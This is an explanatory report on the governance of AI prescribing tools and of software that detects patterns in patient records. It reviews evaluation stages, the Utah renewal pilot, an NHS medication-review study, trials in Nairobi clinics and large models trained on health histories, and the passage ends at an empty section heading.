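# Governing AI-assisted prescribing and the detection of patterns in patient records before formal evaluation is complete

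## What the tools do, and what it means to use them before evaluation

AI-assisted prescribing is the use of artificial intelligence to suggest, check, draft, renew or issue a prescription, whoever makes the final decision. Longitudinal pattern detection is the related use of software to search months or years of a patient's records for trends or combinations that suggest disease, deterioration or harm from medicines. Tools of both kinds can reach patients before any trial has shown whether patients do better with them. Terms in this field are loose. The American Psychiatric Association's *AI Prescribing Blog* (2026), for instance, uses "AI prescribing" for everything from a recommendation that a physician reviews to a system that renews prescriptions independently.

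### The steps of prescribing

A common six-step model of prescribing comes from the World Health Organization's *Guide to Good Prescribing*, a 1990s manual for medical students. The model grew out of an unpublished 1984 study of Dutch general practitioners and clinicians, and ten years of teaching (de Vries, Richir and Tichelaar, 2012). Pollock, Bazaldua and Dobbie (2007), in *Appropriate Prescribing of Medications*, adapted it for family doctors. The doctor defines the patient's problem, sets an aim for treatment, chooses a drug, starts it with clear details, informs and warns the patient, and then regularly evaluates the treatment, including whether to stop it.

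One of their cases shows why that final step matters. A 70-year-old woman takes anti-inflammatory painkillers for arthritis. A colleague of her doctor finds she has high blood pressure and prescribes a calcium channel blocker, and then her ankles swell. Neither prescription looks plainly wrong on its own, but the painkiller may have caused the high blood pressure, and the blood pressure drug may have caused the swelling. Doctors call this a prescribing cascade, and the right response may be to stop the first drug rather than add a third.

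Prescribing can be divided into steps where software can be used: choosing a drug, setting the dose, checking for dangers, issuing the prescription, renewing it, monitoring the patient, and stopping the drug. AI has reached most of these steps, but the evidence for it is very uneven.

The most striking results on choosing and dosing drugs come from simulation. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez, 2026) discusses two systems. AMIE, a conversational system, planned treatment for simulated patients over several visits and beat primary care physicians on the harder questions of a test built from American and British national formularies. MIRA went further, because it could order tests and prescribe inside a sealed-off copy of an electronic record system. Its medication safety results were encouraging, though it prescribed overlapping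 treatments in three instances, each of which reviewers judged clinically reasonable. Among the fields in a prescription, it was least accurate on the route, meaning how the drug enters the body. Even an error rate that looks trivial in simulation may matter a good deal when a system writes orders all day.

Computers have long helped check for drug interactions, and Pollock and colleagues were already recommending electronic prescribing tools for this purpose in 2007. Patients now ask general chatbots about interactions, often with no clinician involved. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT confidently reported no interaction between the Covid drug Paxlovid and the heart drug verapamil, although the two interact dangerously.

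It is rarer for an AI tool to issue a new prescription. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) identifies only one published prospective trial of autonomous AI prescribing, a 2025 study of a system named daGOAT. The system analysed transplant patients' laboratory data and prescribed a drug to prevent a severe immune complication, subject to a physician's veto. Automated renewal, by contrast, has reached the public in a Utah pilot, which ABC News described in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

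Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues count flagging a missing monitoring test among the lower-risk uses of AI. For example, a patient on the blood pressure drug lisinopril needs follow-up blood tests for potassium and kidney function. They place stopping a drug among the riskier uses, for which they want both a pharmacist and a prescriber to validate the AI's output. This scheme is their own proposal, and no one has yet validated it prospectively.

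The WHO model has no separate step for renewal. In principle, a doctor who renews a prescription has evaluated the treatment and concluded that it should continue. In practice, a tired doctor may sign the renewal with little or no review. Much of the dispute over automated refills is about which description is more accurate.

### Four grades of authority

The same step can carry very different risks depending on what the software is allowed to do without a person. Most tools can be sorted into four grades on this basis.

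- **The AI informs.** It displays a warning, a summary or a list of options, and the clinician writes any prescription.
- **The AI drafts.** It fills in the order, and nothing happens until a clinician approves it (prior review).
- **The AI acts, subject to later review.** The prescription takes effect, and a clinician afterwards examines all such decisions or a sample of them.
- **The AI acts alone.** No clinician routinely looks at its decisions. It passes a case to a person only when a rule or its own uncertainty requires this, a transfer known as escalation.

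A tool that drafts prescriptions differs from one that only informs the physician, because its answer becomes the default and departing from it takes effort. *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, a nationwide survey, describes software that monitors the patient's data and fills in every detail of a prescription, which the physician then accepts, changes or vetoes. Clinicians working under time pressure may accept such output with less scrutiny than it needs, a tendency called automation bias.

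When review happens after the fact, the patient may have taken the drug before a reviewer finds the mistake, so the review helps later patients more than this one. When the AI acts alone, there isn't even a later review. LaRocco and colleagues point out that the system's estimate of its own confidence then becomes the only mechanism for deciding whether a clinician sees the case, and they note that language models tend to be overconfident.

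Two other scales track how much of the work the machine does. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) borrows from self-driving cars and surgical robots to define assisted, cooperative and autonomous levels. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) has six levels, from no AI at all to AI with no human involvement. For patient safety, it is often more useful to know when a person checks the machine's work, which a level such as "minor human supervision" does not specify. The word "autonomous" does not specify this either. LaRocco and colleagues call the daGOAT study a trial of autonomous prescribing even though a physician held a veto.

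Each function of a program needs its own grade, because the same program may warn about drug interactions, draft new orders and renew old ones without human involvement.

LaRocco and colleagues asked 136 prescribers in the United States about AI that issues prescriptions without a physician reviewing each decision. For refills of low-risk drugs, 23.5% supported it for patients who were not medically complex and 14% for patients who were. Support was 5% or lower for new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs. Most respondents came from a single university-associated hospital system, and the researchers expect some negative bias, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the gap between low-risk refills and the other prescriptions is probably real.

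### Patterns across years of records

Suppose a 58-year-old woman has a yearly blood test that estimates how much blood her kidneys filter each minute. Her last four results are 92, 84, 75 and 67. Doctors commonly treat a result below 60 as needing attention, so each of hers looks acceptable on its own. Together, they show a loss of about 8 points a year, when ageing alone would account for roughly 1. At that rate, she will fall below 60 within another year.

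A program that compares each new result with the old ones can flag the decline now. If it also checks her prescriptions, it may find that she began taking an anti-inflammatory painkiller daily shortly before her kidney function began to decline. That combination suggests harm from a medicine, and it matters for prescribing because kidney function helps determine which drugs and doses are safe for her. The flag does not prove anything, because she may have been dehydrated on the day of one test, or the laboratory may have changed its method.

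Hospitals mostly find medication harm after long delays, by looking back through records and incident reports. Scott, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Using generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, suggest that language models could read the records and track such harm in real time. A detection tool used this way only provides information, but its flags can still lead to blood tests, referrals and changes of treatment, so a weak tool can do harm without prescribing anything.

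### The stages of formal evaluation

In the strict sense, formal evaluation is a planned study of how a tool affects care and patients, which has a comparison group and measures outcomes fixed in advance. Several stages lead up to this study, and one follows it.

| Stage | What the evaluators do | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on past records | Run a fixed version of the tool on old records, preferably from other hospitals and later years | Does it give correct answers for patients it did not learn from? |
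| Silent running | Run it on live records and hide the output from those who give care | Does it still work when data arrive late, incomplete and in full volume? |
| Small live study | Show the output to a limited group of clinicians and watch what they do | How do people use it, and what goes wrong? |
| Comparative trial | Assign patients or clinics at random to care with the tool or without it | Do patients do better? |
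| Surveillance | Keep measuring after general release | Does it still perform, and for everyone? |

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* describes nearly the same path for AI that guides treatment with heart-rhythm drugs. It has six stages because it separates testing on the developers' own data from testing on data from other places and periods.

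The early stages of evaluation cannot replace the later ones. The kidney program, for example, might identify declining patients in old records almost perfectly and still not help them. Most of them may already see a kidney specialist, doctors may get so many flags that they stop opening them, or doctors may respond to the flags without improving patients' outcomes. Accuracy on past records cannot rule out any of these problems. *TRIAGE*, a reporting framework for clinical AI, says more generally that a tool's usefulness depends on whether it improves decisions without adding harms such as alert fatigue.

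The word "prospective" is particularly confusing. A silent study is prospective because it follows patients forward in time, but it cannot show benefit because nobody acts on the output. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* warns against taking "prospective" to mean that a study can show benefit. It recommends DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for early live studies under which researchers describe the users, the workflow and any safety problems.

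Evidence quickly becomes scarce as clinical AI moves from development into use. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 for peer-reviewed empirical work on clinical AI after the development stage. They included eighteen studies and reports across all of medicine, many of them in radiology, and only some examined tools in live use. They did not systematically search regulators' files or hospitals' internal reports, so they may have missed some monitoring. For prescribing, a 2023 review of AI in primary care medication found no studies of systems with higher autonomy. The daGOAT trial has appeared since, as have simulations of AMIE and MIRA, though the simulations show capability without establishing what happens to patients.

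Using a tool "before evaluation" usually means using it after it has performed well on past records or simulated cases, but before any comparative trial has reported results.

### Why the tools arrive early

Software changes faster than trials run. Scott and colleagues note that an update, possibly unannounced, can change how a generative AI tool behaves, so a one-time evaluation may describe a system that no longer exists. Their own review was published in November 2025, about 15 months after the August 2024 cutoff for its literature search, and a trial that recruits patients and waits for outcomes will often take longer. For high-risk uses, they consider freezing the tool while the trial runs, but patients and clinicians then go without any fixes the developer makes in the meantime.

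Officials most often justify AI prescribing by citing a shortage of clinicians. The American Psychiatric Association attributes the push for it to provider shortages, rising costs and growing demand. Margaret Busse, whose department oversees the Utah pilot, argued in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that clinicians are overstretched, especially in rural areas, and that automating routine renewals would free them for harder cases.

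Scope growth is the addition of functions to a tool after its approval for narrower ones. The ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes, could grow this way. Australia's medicines regulator exempts scribes from its medical device rules if they only provide documentation. But Scott and colleagues observe that scribes could also give advice during the visit, such as pointing out an overlooked test result. By then the clinic has installed the product and trained its staff, and the new function may arrive as an ordinary update. Patients can use general chatbots without a clinic installing anything.

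### The case for and against early use

Those who object to early use argue that a renewal is a chance to notice problems. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave Straight Arrow News the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash when asking for a refill, and a clinician then has to work out whether the drug is to blame. One respondent to the survey by LaRocco and colleagues pointed out that prescribers use refill requests to keep track of who is due for follow-up, and lose that reminder when a tool handles the requests. Psychiatrists add that their decisions often rest on small changes in mood or circumstances that a questionnaire may miss. If the tool has a systematic flaw, it will repeat it for every similar patient, possibly for a long time before anyone notices.

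Delaying these tools also harms patients, though the harm is harder to see. A patient who cannot get an appointment may run out of medicine, and no incident report will record it. Supporters also dispute the implied comparison with a careful doctor. *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription* describes ordinary prescribing as subject to biases and mental shortcuts, and as varying substantially between physicians and even for the same physician. It argues that AI could help physicians weigh far more information than they can hold in mind. Sara Gerke, a law professor who co-wrote a critical paper on the Utah pilot, accepts in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns* that automated refills may meaningfully improve adherence in certain cases. But she and her co-writers note that people also stop taking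 medicines because of cost, side effects or confusing instructions, which faster refills do not address.

Much of the disagreement depends on quantities that nobody has measured well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask a tool for a renewal. Fifty of them would otherwise have gone without their medicine for a while, and 10 others have a new problem that the tool misses but a clinician would have caught. Whether the tool does more good than harm depends on how bad each outcome is, which varies by drug. Two weeks without a cholesterol tablet usually does little harm, while a few missed days of a blood thinner can lead to a stroke. A missed problem can also be dangerous, such as a rise in potassium in someone taking lisinopril. Early use will provide real numbers only if someone also tracks similar patients who did not use the tool.

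Pattern detection carries a different balance of risks. Acting on an unproven flag may lead to needless tests and worry, while waiting for a trial may mean some patients learn of a failing kidney a few years late. A clinician normally reviews a flag before any treatment, which makes early use easier to defend, provided the clinician has time to look into it.

Few participants in the dispute want to ban these tools or allow their unrestricted use. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that he does not oppose AI prescribing but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. The American Psychiatric Association accepts carefully designed pilots, with human oversight of higher-risk decisions and independent clinical validation before widespread use. Utah's officials began by having doctors review the AI's renewals. The participants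 disagree about how much evidence should be required before that review is relaxed, and who should decide.

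## How AI prescribing tools reach a recommendation, and where they go wrong

A prescribing tool gathers facts about a patient, checks a drug against them and makes a recommendation. Suppose a 78-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, asks an online service for another 90 days of the blood thinner rivaroxaban. Studies of real tools have found errors at most of the steps her request would go through.

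### What the tool reads

A patient's dispensing history shows what pharmacies gave her. Her doctor's medicine list shows what someone intended her to take, and may still include drugs she stopped years ago. Her blood results show how well her kidneys were working on the day of the test. None of these sources shows what she took this morning. Ibuprofen makes bleeding more likely in someone on rivaroxaban, but if she buys it at the supermarket, the tool will probably have no record of it unless she is asked.

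Tools differ greatly in how much patient information they read. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) describes a request to Doctronic, the company that runs Utah's automated renewal service. The patient confirms that she is in Utah, names the medicine and a pharmacy, uploads an identity document and a selfie, and pays $4. The service then checks that a prescription history exists, though its website did not explain which clinical factors it weighs. According to Drug Topics (2026), patients also photograph their old labels. A label is good evidence that someone once prescribed the drug, but it can't show that a cardiologist stopped it last month. Whether the service should have to read the patient's existing health record was still undecided in May 2026, when it was the subject of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

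*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) went much further, giving a language model each patient's whole coded history in date order. Patients in the area studied, part of north-west England, averaged about 1,000 recorded events each. But the model had no free-text notes and only part of the hospital record, where the reason for a prescribing decision is often recorded. It sometimes assumed that patients were taking whatever a doctor had prescribed, and it did not always account for drugs that specialists manage outside the general practice record.

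Patients' answers can fill some of these gaps if the tool asks the right questions. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji discussed a 2026 randomised study of language models used by the general public. He argued that working from unstructured and incomplete information is a core clinical skill, and that clinicians are still better at it in real-world triage. Renewing a prescription is simpler than triage, but it also relies on incomplete information. For example, a patient may truthfully answer "no" to a question about side effects because she blames her dizziness on the weather.

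### How rules and a language model divide the work

A fixed rule is an instruction that someone wrote in advance, such as "refuse any drug that is not on the list". It gives the same answer every time, and anyone can read it to see why. Rules suit questions with definite answers. Doctronic's service, for example, can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, and only for drugs on its formulary. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the formulary at 191 entries. A language model is better suited to material that nobody could list in advance, such as a note reading "stopped statin herself, legs ache".

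Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tried both approaches. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the decision trees that Penda built into its record system in 2019 and 2020. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90%, though Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time. The trees covered only some common conditions, and clinicians still made many mistakes in cases the trees didn't cover.

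Penda's newer tool, AI Consult, uses both. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the record system sends the visit notes so far to GPT-4o, a language model made by OpenAI, with instructions that include worked examples and a summary of clinical guidelines. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow means the advice is optional to read, and red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The model chooses the colour, but ordinary rules determine when the model is called and what each colour does.

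Unlike rules, language models can give different answers to the same question. Normand and colleagues ran their model ten times on each patient. When the first run flagged a patient, 96.4% of later runs did too, but when the first run found nothing, only 62.9% of later runs also found nothing. At the 96.4% rate, a renewal tool that refused a patient's request would give a different answer to about one in 28 repeat requests. A rule that checks for earlier refusals could prevent this.

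### Interactions, contraindications and kidney doses

A rule-based interaction check converts each product name into its active ingredients and looks up every pair in a database. Ten medicines make 45 pairs. If one is missing from the medication list, the software skips nine of those pairs without warning and may report no problems. A contraindication check works similarly but compares each drug with the patient's diagnoses and allergies, so it depends on a complete problem list.

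Kidney-adjusted dosing needs a calculation. For many drugs, the standard estimate of kidney function is the Cockcroft–Gault formula, which for a woman is:

(140 − age) × weight in kg × 0.85 ÷ (72 × blood creatinine in mg/dL)

American labelling for rivaroxaban in atrial fibrillation sets the daily dose at 20 mg if creatinine clearance is above 50 mL/min and 15 mg if it is 50 or below. Suppose the 78-year-old's creatinine is 1.0 and her record gives her weight as 72 kg. The formula gives a clearance of 52.7, so the tool renews 20 mg. But she has lost 12 kg since that weight was recorded. At 60 kg her clearance is 43.9, and she should be taking 15 mg. The tool's arithmetic is correct, but the 20 mg dose increases her risk of bleeding. A rule that rejects old weights would have caught the problem, but it would also delay renewals for many patients whose weight has not changed.

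A language model can also attempt these checks from memory, as the one in the NHS study did. It had no access to a drug reference, and it got facts wrong in 25 of the 178 failures the researchers catalogued. It misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of the angina drug isosorbide mononitrate, as a product containing the blood thinner clopidogrel in one case, a calcium channel blocker in another and an opioid in a third. It treated creams as if they carried the same risks as tablets, and for 11 patients it applied thresholds that contradicted British guidelines.

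Invented facts are hard to notice because the reasoning around them is usually sensible. They are also probably the easiest failures to fix, since software can look up what a product contains. Normand and colleagues suggest such lookups but warn that correct facts would not fix most of the failures.

### Correct pharmacology, wrong patient

The researchers attributed the other 153 failures, or 86%, to context. In 51 cases the model was overconfident when it should have sought more information. One patient was taking methotrexate, which suppresses the immune system, with an anti-inflammatory painkiller. The model correctly identified the interaction and advised withholding methotrexate, but it did not account for the risk of a serious disease flaring up or the need for a specialist to decide.

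In another 49 failures, the model applied a guideline to a patient it did not fit. In one case, an 80-year-old woman with heart failure, kidney disease and frailty had come off aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs nine months earlier. The model treated each missing drug as an omission and recommended restarting all four, which might have been good advice for a younger patient.

In 30 cases the model was wrong about how British doctors prescribe. A 56-year-old woman had prescriptions for ramipril tablets of 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg, because no single tablet contains the 3.75 mg she needed. The model flagged this as a duplication and recommended stopping the 1.25 mg tablet. In the remaining 23 failures, the model recommended a reasonable change but an unsafe way to make it, such as stopping amitriptyline abruptly instead of tapering it, or stopping a contraceptive pill before arranging a replacement.

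The 86% figure depends somewhat on how the researchers sorted the cases. The group labelled overconfident includes nine patients in whom the model missed a safety concern, such as the absence of folic acid alongside methotrexate, which looks more like a gap in knowledge or attention than a failure of context. If those nine were reclassified, failures of context would still outnumber the others by about four to one.

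The model's instructions may have contributed to some of its errors. They required it to recommend a specific action and did not allow a referral alone. Their example of a good recommendation was to stop the heart drug verapamil immediately because the patient also took a beta-blocker. The one failure that a clinician classed as potentially severe was advice to stop verapamil immediately in a patient who needed it to control heart rate. Normand and colleagues accept that the push for decisiveness may have contributed to the model's overconfidence. Yet the instructions also warned explicitly that doctors often combine two prescriptions to reach a dose, and the model still failed to account for this.

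### How often the NHS model was right

An experienced clinician reviewed the model's output for 277 patients and judged that 206 of them had a problem requiring action. The model flagged all 206, a sensitivity of 100%, and correctly left 59 of the other 71 unflagged, a specificity of 83.1%.

The model did worse as the questions became more specific. Among the 206 patients with a problem, it identified all the issues correctly in 121, and in 71 of those it also proposed the right intervention, so its output was fully correct for 34% of the 206. The published figure of 46.9% is higher because it includes the 59 patients for whom the correct answer was to do nothing.

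In this study, the clinician who judged whether the model had made errors could see its answers. Normand and colleagues tried to estimate how much this mattered. From how often the model contradicted itself between runs, they calculated that it should have agreed with a fixed set of correct answers about 87.8% of the time on whether a patient had a problem. The clinician agreed with it 95.7% of the time, which suggests that seeing the model's answers made the clinician more likely to agree with them. The true error rate may therefore be higher than the reported one.

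A clinician estimated that 48.3% of the failures would cause no harm if someone followed the advice unchecked, 43.5% only mild harm, and 7.5% moderate harm, meaning extra treatment or a permanent injury. But the model did worse on patients taking more medicines, who most need a review. Its average score fell from 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines to 0.65 for those on fifteen or more.

The main model, gpt-oss-120b, was an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The team lacked the computing power to test the largest models then available. Two much smaller models scored far worse, including one that its makers had tuned for medicine. A newer model might well make fewer mistakes, but it would still lack the free-text notes.

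Pharmacists already do much of this checking, so pairing them with a language model is an obvious arrangement to study, but the evidence for it is thin. Normand and colleagues summarise a 2025 review of AI in medication safety that found only one study in a real clinical setting. Nearly all the others used invented cases or multiple-choice questions, and the review was inconclusive on whether AI reduces harm from medicines. The evidence for pharmacists working with older software is stronger. The evidence Normand and colleagues cite that targeted medication reviews reduce adverse events includes a 2012 cluster-randomised trial in which pharmacists led a computer-supported effort to reduce medication errors. That trial does not show that a language model would do as well in the same role.

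### Fewer errors, similar outcomes in Nairobi

Penda's clinics provide the best evidence on what happens when clinicians use such a tool with real patients. In early 2025 Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran without showing them its output. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a one-year internship. The study by Korom and colleagues covered nearly 40,000 visits, and 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which group each visit came from.

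Treatment errors were 12.7% less common with the tool (95% confidence interval 6.8% to 18.3%), and diagnostic errors were 16% less common. The tool prevented about one treatment error for every 14 visits. Combined with the 12.7% reduction, this implies that physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool. "Treatment" included patient education and follow-up instructions as well as drugs, so many of these errors were not wrong prescriptions.

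This result calls for caution. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained a treatment error only slightly more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The physicians judged visits from the written record, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians.

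AI Consult's signals matched the physicians' ratings fairly well but were not reliable for individual patients. Physicians found a treatment error in 68.1% of visits where the tool's final treatment signal was red, and in 33.6% where it was green. In one case the tool failed to suggest an alternative to a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy.

A correct warning also has to reach the clinician. Early in the rollout, an infant with low oxygen died after AI Consult raised several red alerts, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which a version running in the background, hidden from the clinician, also raised red alerts. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable.

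On follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer. The answers may also be a poor measure of care. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

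In June 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reported a larger test of outcomes, a trial that randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not.

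After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the result reversed to favour the tool, with an odds ratio of 0.77. This is probably because the clinics contributed very unequally to the two groups. One supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. If some clinics see sicker patients, the raw percentages partly reflect differences between clinics. The adjusted figure is the better guide, but its confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not show a benefit, although a large effect in either direction is unlikely.

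As in the earlier study, reviewers preferred the care given with the tool. Experts were more likely to rate the treatment plan as appropriate when clinicians had the tool (odds ratio 1.71). But the trial found no difference in correct antibiotic use, a more concrete test of prescribing, although that comparison included only a few hundred patients. Experts judged about 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and about 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of the visits with these alerts.

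Care may improve on paper while patients do about the same because the improvements are too small or too irrelevant to matter. Another possible reason is that most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so even a useful tool has few failures to prevent. If AI Consult averted one failure in ten, the failure rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, and a simple trial would need around 146,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Agweyu and colleagues also estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as hospital admissions and deaths.

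Fourteen days can also be too short to detect benefits and harms that appear later. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a Penda clinical officer credits AI Consult with helping her find a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A benefit like that might take months or years to appear in any outcome, as might many harms from long-term medicines.

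### What 99.2% agreement means

When Utah announced its renewal pilot in January 2026, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's statement that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. This is the best-known figure about Doctronic, but the study behind it did not measure errors or outcomes. Doctronic's *AI Doctor Achieves 99% Treatment Plan Consistency with Clinicians* presents the result as accuracy matching that of experienced physicians.

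*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 consecutive urgent-care visits from one week in March 2025. Hayat, Kudrautsau and their colleagues all own shares in Doctronic, whose chatbot interviewed each patient and wrote a note with possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician received the note and then saw the patient by video. Another language model later compared the chatbot's plan with the clinician's and judged them compatible in 496 cases (99.2%).

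The clinicians had the AI's plan before they made their own, which may explain some of the agreement. The standard for calling two plans "compatible" was also generous. In one published example, a woman had a sore throat and an upset stomach. The chatbot rated a virus as the most likely cause and proposed a strep test, with antibiotics if it was positive. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep, and decided to treat for strep. Hayat and colleagues counted the two plans as concordant, although only the clinician had found out about the daughter's diagnosis, the most important fact in the case. They write that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy", and they did not follow the patients up.

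A stricter definition of agreement can produce a very different figure. UCSF CODEX's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality* reports that a study of another company's AI at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles health system, found agreement in 56.8% of 461 urgent-care visits. The diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals all had to match, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *Is the Chatbot Smarter Than Your Doctor?*. The lower figure does not mean that the AI was worse, because an agreement rate counts against a tool when it is right and the doctor is wrong, and in its favour when both make the same mistake. Expert reviewers in the Cedars-Sinai study rated the AI's recommendations as optimal more often than the physicians' (77.1% against 67.1%), according to Hayat and colleagues.

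Even a perfect agreement study of urgent care would provide little evidence about renewals. The patients in Doctronic's study had a median age of 39, and their most common complaints were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis. Such visits involve working out what a new symptom means and how to treat it, whereas a renewal involves deciding whether anything has changed that should stop a drug already prescribed. That decision may depend on a potassium level or blood pressure that nobody has measured for a year.

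High agreement is also easy to achieve on renewals, because most requests are safe to grant. If 980 of every 1,000 are safe, a program that approved everything would agree with a careful doctor 98% of the time and catch none of the 20 patients who needed attention. A useful study would report how many of those 20 requests the tool stopped and how many of the 980 it held up. The doctors the tool is compared with would need to see the full record, including anything the tool could not read, and decide before seeing the tool's answer.

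## How software finds patterns across years of records, and what a flag is worth

A prescribing tool usually runs when someone asks for a drug. Pattern detection software also searches the records of patients who have not contacted the clinic, so it can find problems that nobody has raised.

Most of these tools put a patient's records in chronological order, then feed them to a model that estimates the chance of a future event, such as a hospital admission within a year. If the estimate is above a threshold, the software produces a flag, and someone has to decide what to do about it.

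### Risk scores built from chosen facts

Older risk scores reduce a patient's history to a short list of facts. PRISM, a tool that the Welsh Government commissioned for general practice, estimates each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. According to the trial protocol *Predictive risk stratification model*, PRISM's developers used the records of 300,000 people and kept the 37 variables that best predicted admission. These cover earlier hospital and GP care and how deprived the patient's area is. PRISM sorts each practice's patients into four groups, and the top group contains the 0.5% at highest risk.

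Scores of this kind typically give each fact a weight, add up the weights and convert the total into a probability. They can include some information about timing, such as "two admissions last year", but the order in which a patient's illnesses appeared usually doesn't affect the score.

### Models trained on whole health histories

Newer models work more like the language models behind chatbots, except that they predict the next medical event instead of the next piece of text. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (2025) describes one called Delphi-2M. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues turned each person's history into a list of diagnoses and the age at which each first appeared, then added sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. They also inserted "no event" markers at random, about one every five years, to break up long gaps.

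Delphi-2M estimates a daily rate for each of 1,256 diagnoses and for death. If a rate λ stays constant for t days, the chance of the event in that time is 1 − e^(−λt). A rate of 0.0002 a day, for example, gives a chance of about 7% over a year. Each new diagnosis changes the rates. In one participant, a series of digestive diseases raised the estimated risk of pancreatic cancer 19-fold.

The researchers trained Delphi-2M on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research study of volunteers. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who develops a disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Delphi-2M averaged about 0.76 across all diagnoses, and 0.70 when predicting ten years ahead. On the records of 1.9 million Danes it averaged 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar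 British test.

These results are respectable for a single model that covers so many diseases, but they leave a lot of uncertainty about any one person. When Delphi-2M simulated people's health from the age of 60, it correctly predicted about 17% of diagnoses in the first year, compared with 12% to 13% for predictions from age and sex alone. For diabetes, it did worse than a single blood test, HbA1c.

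Delphi-2M would also have missed the falling kidney function of the woman described in the first section. It uses no blood results or prescriptions, so her record would have looked unremarkable until a doctor diagnosed kidney disease. Shmatko and colleagues suggest adding both kinds of data.

Epic, which supplies electronic record systems to many American hospitals, has built models that generate many possible futures for a patient. The estimated risk of an event is the share of those futures that include it, so if 6 of 60 include a stroke, the estimate is 10%. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes the models, which Epic first called Comet and now calls Curiosity. They were trained on the records of 118 million patients from Cosmos, a database of de-identified records from health systems that use Epic's software.

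This method gives coarse estimates for rare diseases. With 60 simulations, the lowest possible estimate above zero is about 1.7%, but in the tests of newly developing disease, fewer than 1.5% of patients developed each condition. Waxler and colleagues found that more simulations improved these predictions but required more computing.

The largest model matched or beat single-purpose models on most of the 78 tasks. Its AUC for predicting readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital was 0.77, compared with 0.72 for the best single-purpose model. It did worse than single-purpose models at predicting heart disease and stroke in patients treated for high cholesterol, and the researchers could not explain why.

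Waxler and colleagues also tested whether the model could anticipate 18 diseases of the liver, pancreas, bile ducts and joints. For most of these diseases, it flagged over a quarter of the eventual patients weeks before diagnosis. But the model may have flagged what a doctor already suspected, because a doctor who suspects pancreatic cancer, for example, orders blood tests and scans, and those orders enter the record. They acknowledge that their analysis cannot separate this from a real early warning.

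All of these tests used old records, and most of the researchers worked for Epic. In August 2026, twenty healthcare organisations were working to validate Curiosity, and Epic planned to build it into its record system in March 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Epic's *Comet* promises to evaluate whether the model performs well enough for each use. That evaluation could consist entirely of accuracy checks, without a trial of whether patients benefit.

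### Language models that summarise a chart

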